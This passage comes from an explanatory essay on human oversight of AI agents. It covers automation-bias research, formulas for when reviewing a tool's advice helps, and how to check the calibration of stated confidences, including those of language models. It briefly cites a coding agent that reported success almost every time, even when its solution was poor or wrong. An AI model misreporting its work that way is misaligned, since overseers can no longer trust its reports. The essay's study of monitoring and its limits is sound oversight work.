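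Doctors don't always follow a language model's advice, though. In another randomised trial, which Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Evidently the doctors either didn't get its best advice or didn't take it. The trauma doctors in the previous section seldom changed their answers in response to a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

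People may also accept a recommendation that they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each. Every case came with a recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

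On average, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the correct ones. So they noticed some of the difference, but often didn't act on it. It's hard to say how much of this was undue deference, because the researchers didn't ask for an independent diagnosis, and most participants were nurses, who may not have been able to give one.

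### What happens before a commission error

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what people had checked and noticed before accepting a wrong diagnosis. They used the life-support simulation from the previous section and gave all 88 engineering students the acting aid, which diagnosed a fault and carried out the repair once the student confirmed. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. They could compare the answers with the computer's log of what the student had opened.

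Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they did so in three different ways:

- Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed to check it.
- Four had opened all of them but couldn't report correctly what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had in fact been much lower.
- One remembered the contradictory readings correctly and had accepted the diagnosis anyway, but couldn't give a clear reason.

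The four who had looked at everything probably hadn't forgotten the readings, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble remembering them. Manzey and colleagues call it "looking but not seeing" when someone checks the readings but misses that they contradict the diagnosis. They had already suspected this in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it hadn't slowed down.

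The engineer from the earlier example could also open the record of approved changes, expecting to find nothing, and skim past the line showing that the folder's owner agreed. If the company logged which records its engineers opened, this would count as a proper check.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the tool without consulting easily available evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the tool anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues say the weak form suggests negligence, while the strong form means treating the tool as a higher authority than one's own judgement.

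Six of the eleven students therefore showed weak automation bias, and one showed the strong form. The other four don't fit well into either category because they consulted the evidence but weren't aware of what it said. Calling them negligent also seems unfair, since they opened every reading they were supposed to.

Only one student showed strong automation bias, but such bias can be deadly in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile system, which mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War and killed three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

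Researchers have two main explanations for automation bias: people use the tool's message as a shortcut to save effort, or they trust the tool more than it deserves. Which explanation fits better may depend on how easily people can see the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early studies by Skitka's group, where the evidence was in plain view, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people would follow wrong advice. In a later study the relationship was fairly weak, and Skitka's group argued that attention and effort matter more when the evidence is harder to get. This is plausible, because people who don't look for the evidence can miss it even if they don't think highly of the tool.

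### Omissions that laziness doesn't explain

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that researchers and designers are too quick to blame complacency, especially for omission errors. Their main example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists, who then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software helped some radiologists with some cases but led others to make more mistakes, and it could do so even when they said they distrusted it.

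One possible explanation is that a screening programme can recall only so many women. If the software's marks lead a radiologist to recall more of them, the radiologist may compensate by no longer recalling women for slightly suspicious spots that the software hasn't marked. The radiologist could then find more cancers overall and still miss one that they would have caught without the software.

False marks can also do harm. Software that catches most cancers tends to mark many harmless spots too, and ruling out each one takes time and attention that the radiologist could have spent on the rest of the image. When a correct mark sits among several obviously false ones, the radiologist may dismiss them all and miss a cancer that the software found, an error that over-reliance doesn't explain.

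Finally, paying less attention to unmarked areas may be reasonable. If the software rarely misses a cancer, the absence of a mark is evidence that an area has no cancer. A radiologist who learns this from experience and searches those areas less thoroughly will usually be right, but will tend to miss the same cancers as the software.

Alberdi and colleagues based these explanations on their own study of the software and on earlier research. They don't estimate how common each one is, and they say their list is probably incomplete. A more recent eye-tracking study is consistent with the idea that people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the proportion of cancers the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Readers also looked at these cases less closely. We can't tell from eye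 movements whether a reader was being lazy or reasonably trusted the AI in a case where it happened to be wrong.

If Alberdi and colleagues are right, telling overseers to be more vigilant will prevent only some omissions. An engineer who spends the morning dismissing harmless alerts may not have time to catch a real problem, even if they have little trust in the tool.

### What makes people more or less likely to follow

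Experience with the task seems to help, judging by the studies of mammograms and brain scans. Goddard also cites a study in which doctors were more likely to accept a computer's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. But experience doesn't always protect people, and Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience with a particular tool may even make matters worse, since one study in Goddard's review found that people monitored a system less carefully as they became familiar with it. An engineer who knows a lot about backups is probably well placed to notice a bad recommendation, but two years of using the same oversight tool might not make them any better at noticing one.

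The evidence on workload is mixed. Goddard found studies in which people relied more on automation when they were busy, and one in which harder trials apparently made them inspect the data more closely. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, reports that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so a lighter workload wouldn't eliminate it. Jovchevski and colleagues add that if a workload is so unreasonable that nobody could check properly, the resulting errors shouldn't count as automation bias, and the blame would lie mostly with whoever set the workload.

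Time pressure probably makes people more likely to follow a tool's recommendations, but there is little direct evidence. Choudhury and colleagues gave some participants 45 seconds per case and others as long as they liked. The two groups also saw different cases, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

People are less likely to check a recommendation when checking takes more time or effort. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened on average more than 90% of the readings they needed, but those with the acting aid tended to skip the slowest checks. People may not check even when it's easy. Skitka and colleagues' students only had to glance at another part of the screen, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

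Seeing the tool fail may have a stronger effect. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. With such small numbers, this difference is only just statistically significant. The number of correct diagnoses before the final mistake, either five or 20, made no clear difference. In related experiments by Bahner and colleagues using the same simulation, the share of participants who made commission errors ranged from 21% to 75%.

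Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less at first. Their trust gradually recovered, but they kept checking more carefully, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% for the others. This suggests that seeing a tool fail can leave people with a useful habit of checking, even after they trust it again. However, these sessions lasted only about two hours, whereas an engineer might go months without seeing a wrong recommendation.

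## When is it right to follow the tool?

Checking a recommendation is only worthwhile if it leads to better decisions overall. An engineer who considers every message carefully will catch some of the tool's mistakes, but may also reject some good advice. If the tool is usually right and the engineer is a poor judge of when it isn't, clicking "suspend" every time could lead to better decisions.

### Considering advice case by case

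Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, argue that people who evaluate each piece of an aid's advice can do worse than if they always ignored it or always accepted it. They were writing about 1980s expert systems. In their example, a person solves 60% of problems correctly alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. Because the aid is fallible, the person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. Rejecting advice leaves them less time to solve the problem, so they get only 40% of those cases right. If they can't tell good advice from bad, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, compared with 60% if they had ignored the aid and 70% if they had accepted everything it recommended.

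The result assumes that the person is as likely to accept bad advice as good. Lehner and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that otherwise the weaker problem solver would have to outperform the stronger one before even working on the problem. That seems too pessimistic, because recognising a wrong answer is often easier than finding the right one, and the person may have information that the aid lacks. The engineer might never have spotted the change to the customer folder among thousands of commands, but can still open the record of approved changes and see that the owner agreed to it.

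Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, but it may not help enough. If the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 66%, still below the aid's 70%. People can also do well by knowing their own limits. Suppose they can correctly predict, 70% of the time, whether they would solve a problem alone, and they use the aid only when they expect to fail. Lehner and colleagues calculate that they would then be right 74% of the time, more often than either the person or the aid alone.

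### How good does the overseer have to be?

A simpler formula covers most of these cases. Let *a* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are right. The overseer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct advice. Together they are right in this share of cases:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first part is the correct advice that the overseer leaves alone, and the second is the errors that the overseer corrects. Following every recommendation would give an accuracy of *a*, so review helps only if the corrected errors, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the spoiled advice, *af*. Rearranged, the condition is:

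*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time, and an overseer corrects 60 of its 100 errors. If the overseer also overrides 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, they spoil 45, and accuracy rises to 91.5%. If they override 10%, they spoil 90, and accuracy falls to 87%. A company that counted only the errors caught wouldn't notice the difference, because the overseer catches 60 in both cases.

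The table applies the formula to this overseer and to three of Lehner and colleagues' examples. In those examples, *d* is lower than the share of wrong advice the person rejects, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still not find the right answer.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *f* | *d*/*f* | Ratio needed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half the advice at random | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 55% |
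| Has some ability to judge the advice | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Judges it well, but has a weaker aid | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 6 | 1.2 | 68% |
| Overrides 5% of good advice | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 9 | 91.5% |
| Overrides 10% of good advice | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 9 | 87% |
| Has a very reliable tool | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 99 | 98.6% |

The required ratio climbs steeply as the tool improves. At 99% accuracy it is 99, so an overseer who corrects 60% of the errors can override only about six in every thousand correct recommendations before review lowers accuracy. Few people are likely to be that careful if they judge by whether the advice sounds right. A good record of approved changes could make it possible. If an engineer using the record caught nine in ten of the tool's mistakes and wrongly overrode one in a hundred of its correct recommendations, the ratio would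 be 90, and review would raise the accuracy of a 90% tool to about 98%.

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, a radiologist who copied every one of the last 40 suggestions would have got 70% right. The very experienced radiologists got roughly 71% right, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from a fifth of the correct ones, so they would have done better to defer completely. Choudhury and colleagues' clinicians rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 3. If they behaved the same way with a better tool, then by the formula their review would stop being useful once the tool was right more than about 76% of the time.

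Deferring to a tool can be a good policy even though some of the deference will be undue. An engineer who always follows a tool that is right 99% of the time will sometimes suspend an agent even though the record showed no reason to. But if the engineer's own checks are hasty and unreliable, checking every recommendation could lead to more mistakes.

### When one mistake costs more than another

So far the calculation has treated all mistakes as equally bad. If they aren't, the overseer should multiply the required ratio by the cost of overriding good advice and divide it by the cost of following bad advice:

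*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × (cost of overriding good advice ÷ cost of following bad advice)

The overseer who fixed 60 errors and spoiled 90 good recommendations did harm on balance when following bad advice was as harmful as overriding good advice. If following bad advice is twice as harmful, the 60 corrections make up for 120 spoiled recommendations, so the review is worthwhile. If a tool is right 99% of the time and following its bad advice is 100 times as harmful as overriding its good advice, the required ratio falls from 99 to 0.99. An overseer could reject its recommendations at random and do no worse than by following them all. It might be sensible to stop using such a tool for that decision.

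Deference can also be right when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the tool recommends suspending an agent that seems to be copying customer records to an outside server. If the tool is wrong, suspending the agent makes one backup fail, but dismissing a correct warning could be at least 20 times as bad. If 90% of the tool's warnings are correct, the share of false alarms an engineer catches must then be at least 180 times the share of correct warnings she dismisses. An engineer who catches 60% of the false alarms can therefore dismiss no more than one correct warning in 300. It would be better to suspend the agent first and open the record afterwards. Comparing the harm from each mistake also determines how probable a problem has to be before an intervention is worth making.

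Whether to follow the tool also depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, and an overseer who reviews 1,000 of its recommendations corrects six of the ten errors but wrongly changes two good recommendations. This yields four more correct decisions than following the tool every time. At a minute per check, the review takes almost 17 hours. That may be reasonable if the errors expose customer records, but not if someone can repair each one in five minutes.

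### How much a weaker partner can add

Even a person who weighs the advice perfectly can't add much to a far better tool. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible result when a person and a yes-or-no alarm have separate information about the same event. They measured each one's sensitivity as the number of standard deviations between the average signal from a real problem and the average signal from a harmless event. If real problems and harmless events are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, a sensitivity of 1 means being right about 69% of the time, and a sensitivity of 2 means being right about 84% of the time.

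A person and an alarm that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach a combined sensitivity of about 1.3, or 74% accuracy. But if the alarm has a sensitivity of 2, adding the same person raises the combined sensitivity to at most 2.06, which improves accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the person trusts the alarm slightly too little, the pair does worse than the alarm alone. These figures are optimistic because people and tools usually look at some of the same evidence.

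In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people generally gave too much weight to useless aids and too little to good ones. They adjusted for the quality of the aid, but not enough.

### Comparisons with the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

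The average combines two groups of results that differ widely. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, the two together did worse than the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision and could have matched the AI by always following it.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In both tasks, people could beat the AI only by correcting its wrong answers at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better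 at knowing when to trust themselves.

These experiments varied enormously, and most used AI systems that are now old. *Confirmation bias*, a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer results suggest that the problem has not gone away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover experiments with generative AI, nearly all published since the first review. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

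Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small and perhaps unusual group of experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree closely.

The way people work with the AI may matter as well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying it.

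The results were very different in a second set of data, from 1,621 people who received advice and explanations but couldn't reply. They gained almost only where the AI was right, and they did worse than people without it on every item it got wrong. A message such as "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence" is much closer to this one-way advice. The engineer might do better if they could ask the tool which commands it had flagged as suspicious and whether its input had included the approval.

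### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Most of these experiments took place in artificial settings, where people had little information beyond what the AI had. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large American city received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. These judges also saw details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

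A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when other judges released similar people.

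On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. These judges overruled it about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so the court couldn't have identified them by counting overrides. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

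In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar average effect at 15 firms that used job tests. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

Both studies measure success narrowly, one by misconduct before trial and the other by how well the hires turned out. Even so, they are strong evidence against the assumption that experienced professionals with extra information will usually improve on a recommendation.

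### Why people spoil good advice

People seem to use an aid least effectively when it could help them most. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants had an aid that was right 93% of the time, but they fell well short of the best result they could have achieved by combining its advice with their own judgement. *Leaving money on the table* describes a similar experiment with 127 people, who fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. Participants in both experiments may still have done at least as well as the aid alone, but they wasted good advice.

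Small doubts about a tool's reliability can have a large effect on whether people follow it. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber told people looking for financial fraud that their aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers several explanations. People underestimate how accurate AI systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and tend to trust human judgement more. Perhaps most importantly, someone responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving everything feels like not doing the job. An engineer who reviews the tool's messages might override a few just to feel that they are really reviewing them.

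A less obvious reason doctors have difficulty using AI is that they treat its predictions as independent of their own judgments. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also didn't account for the fact that the AI's predictions and their own readings came from the same images. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow and the AI also predicts it, the second opinion is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same shadow may have caused both errors.

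Patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't have, improved the diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's output with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. This suggests that the engineer would probably find it more useful to open a record the tool hasn't analysed than to reread the command log it has.

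### Rare disasters and other duties

A critic of deference could reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a tool that is 99% accurate makes ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. Nine take five minutes to repair, and one lets an agent delete the company's only backup. An overseer who catches that one mistake but wrongly overrides 30 good recommendations lowers the average accuracy, but the company should still want that overseer.

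This is a good reason to review the decisions where a mistake would be severe, provided the overseer can recognise them. Worrying about disasters doesn't give people that ability. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate bail judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. An engineer who has just read about a deleted backup might similarly start overriding sound advice.

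The value of *a* can also change. A tool that was right 99% of the time with last year's agents may do worse with new ones, and if everybody follows it automatically, the decline may go unnoticed. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend testing how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI output, since an AI that performs well isn't enough to ensure safety. An overseer who generally follows the tool still has a reason to check some of its recommendations, to find out whether following it remains justified.

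Overseers may also have duties unrelated to accuracy. Söffker and Shyshova, in *Reliability or Ethics*, note that people often get the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons, but they question whether this is appropriate when the person is known to be less reliable than the machine. An overseer with a duty to decide can still agree with the tool. The engineer can read the evidence, conclude that the tool is probably more reliable than they are, and suspend the agent. They can then explain the decision to the folder's owner, which they couldn't do if they had accepted the recommendation without reading the evidence.

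It is less clear how much responsibility an overseer has if they always end up agreeing with the tool. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's causal responsibility by how much uncertainty remains about their choices once we know what the tool recommended. If the person always follows the tool, the measure is zero. In their experiments, people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, which gave them more responsibility but made the results worse. A company that appoints such a person to oversee an excellent tool has to accept that they will either contribute very little or make the decisions worse.

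## How can a tool's stated probabilities be checked?

An overseer who knew which recommendations were likely to be wrong could check those and follow the rest. Stated confidence should help with this, provided the numbers are any good. To find out, somebody has to compare them with what actually happened, and has to decide first what each number refers to. In "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence," the 80% could be the probability of any of these claims:

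- The diagnosis is right. The agent went beyond its task.
- The intervention will work. Suspending the agent and restoring the settings will prevent harm that would otherwise occur.
- The intervention is the best one available. Nothing else the engineer could do, including leaving the agent alone, would turn out better.

An intervention can be useless even when the diagnosis is right, for instance because the agent has already copied the records elsewhere. An intervention can also work without being the best choice, if a phone call to the folder's owner would have settled the matter without stopping the backup. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that rejected invalid entries but accepted poor decisions. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was the best available, mediocre or wrong.

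The three probabilities for the engineer's message might be 80%, 70% and 40%. If the tool's designers don't specify which one it displays, nobody can check the number, because nobody knows what would make it correct.

### Calibration and resolution

The diagnosis is the easiest claim to check, since the engineer can usually find out afterwards whether the agent had permission. A tool is well calibrated if about 80% of the diagnoses to which it gives an 80% probability prove right, and likewise for every other probability it states. Its resolution is how well those probabilities separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. Suppose a tool has made 400 recommendations, and the company has established whether each diagnosis was right.

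| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score works on single cases. It counts a right diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between this and the stated confidence, and averages the squares, so lower is better. A right diagnosis at 0.9 adds only 0.01, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The first group averages 0.25 and the second 0.24, which gives 0.245 overall. This score can be split into three parts:

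Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the tool's stated confidence and its accuracy (0.5 × 0.2²). Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 65% (0.05²). Uncertainty (0.65 × 0.35) depends only on overall accuracy.

A tool that always gave 0.65 would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.2275, better than the original tool's 0.245. But its probabilities wouldn't help the engineer choose which messages to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. The company could do slightly better by keeping the original tool and displaying 0.7 wherever it now displays 0.9. That would remove the miscalibration and lower the Brier score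 to 0.225. The gain over the constant is tiny because the tool's probabilities barely separate its good diagnoses from its bad ones.

Researchers often measure this ability by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidences at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The tool in the table gets 0.55. Changing its 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't affect this score, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

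All these measures can mislead. When a tool states many different probabilities, the tester has to group similar ones, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors within a group can cancel out. Errors can also cancel out across different kinds of case. If the 200 recommendations at 0.6 included 100 about file access, of which 80 were right, and 100 about network traffic, of which 40 were right, the tool would look perfectly calibrated at 0.6 but be off by 20 percentage points on each kind. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a guide to medical risk predictions, calls it utopian to expect calibration for every possible kind of case, but a company can at least check the main kinds separately.

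Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. If the tool had used 0.9 only ten times and been right seven times, that would be weak evidence against it, since a well-calibrated tool would be right seven times or fewer about 7% of the time. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. By that standard, even the 400 recommendations in the table are too few, because only 140 were wrong.

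*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy between tools distort comparisons of their calibration by either measure. For example, a tool that is right 90% of the time and always gives 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, far below the 0.2275 of the tool that always gives 0.65, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

### When is a probability high enough to act on?

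Suppose an intervention costs *C* whether or not the fault is real, and averts a loss *L* whenever it is. If the probability of a real fault is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The engineer should therefore act when *pL* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/*L*

If suspending the agent costs $2,000 and a leak of customer records would cost $20,000, the threshold for suspending it is a 10% chance of a leak. Suppose the tool gives a probability of 5% when the true frequency is 15%. An engineer who believes the tool leaves the agent running, which saves $2,000 but costs $3,000 on average. If the tool gave 60% when the true frequency was 70%, the error would be just as large, but the engineer would suspend the agent either way. A company should therefore check calibration most carefully around the probabilities at which its decisions change, because an average over all recommendations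 can hide an error there.

Van Calster and colleagues describe two British formulas for predicting heart disease that were almost equally good at ranking patients, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The second ranked patients slightly better but overestimated their risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the first would select 110.

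The rule needs adjusting when the intervention may fail. If suspending the agent prevents only half of the leaks, the threshold doubles to 20%. The rule also compares suspension only with doing nothing, so suspension can pass the threshold even when another option is better. Suppose the engineer can ask the folder's owner first, at a cost of $100, and no harm will occur while they wait for an answer. If the chance of a real fault is 80%, well above the original 10% threshold, suspending at once costs $2,000, but asking first costs an average of $100 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,700.

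### Why interventions are hard to score

A company can check whether a diagnosis was right, but it can't observe the outcome of an option nobody took. If the engineer suspends the agent and no records leak, the suspension may have prevented a leak, or there may have been no leak to prevent. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message routed to one unit of an organisation. The result shows whether that unit was the right one but, if it wasn't, doesn't show which unit would have been right. The bail study in the previous section had the same problem with detained defendants. The more consistently an engineer follows the tool, the less the company learns about the alternatives.

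Serious faults are also rare. If one agent task in 1,000 involves a serious unauthorised change, a company would need about 200,000 tasks to collect 200 examples.

By then, conditions may have changed. Suppose 20% of the access changes a tool examines are unauthorised, and a certain pattern in the command log correctly raises the probability to 80%. The pattern must then be 16 times as common among unauthorised changes as among authorised ones. If a better agent reduces unauthorised changes to 5% of the total and that ratio stays the same, the correct probability falls to 46%. A tool that still gives 80% is now badly overconfident, even though the tool hasn't changed. Medicine has a similar problem, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, notes that the developers of one established set of scores periodically re-estimate them.

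Three kinds of test can recover some of the missing information.

**Randomised trials.** Where either response would be acceptable, the company can decide at random whether to follow the recommendation. Suppose harm occurs in 30% of the cases left alone and 6% of those where the engineer suspends the agent. Suspension then reduces harm by 24 percentage points on average. The share of cases in which it prevents harm could be anywhere from 24% to 30%, because suspension might have caused some of the harm in the second group. By running the comparison separately at each level of stated confidence, the company could check whether suspension helps more when the tool is more confident. But it couldn't responsibly leave the decision to chance when customer records seem to be leaking.

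Unlike a doctor with a patient, a company can save a copy of the agent and its files, then run the same situation again with and without the intervention. It has to do this many times because agents behave differently from one run to the next. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used repeated runs to study a slightly different question, whether agents can predict their own success. Each model made 32 attempts at every task, each in a fresh copy of the computer environment. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. The larger GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and succeeded 26 times. A single failure would have been compatible with either prediction. Replays are less useful when the outcome depends on things the company can't copy, such as an outside server or a colleague who would have noticed the problem and phoned.

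**Simulated faults.** Testers can deliberately make unauthorised changes in a safe copy of the system, so they know the correct diagnosis and can produce as many rare faults as they need. But they also choose how common the faults are, so the share of warnings that prove right may be very different in real use, as in the fall from 80% to 46%. Testers can correct for this if they know the real rate of faults, but they can't easily correct for planted faults being more obvious than real ones.

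### How well calibrated are language models?

A recommending tool for AI agents would probably be a language model itself. It would assign a probability to each word it might produce next, and it could also state its confidence in words, as in "80% confidence." An overseer normally sees only the stated confidence, which can disagree with the model's internal probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they are right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it.

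*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but that further training to make them follow instructions and please users tends to worsen their calibration. OpenAI documented this effect in its GPT-4 report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

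*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now old. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right. They were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. If oversight tools behave similarly, their stated probabilities will be least reliable in the difficult cases where an overseer most needs them.

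The best models' stated probabilities can do well on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they could have got by guessing and always stating 25% confidence. These scores partly reflect how often a model was right, but Gemini's stated probabilities also helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have given it a worse score, 0.143.

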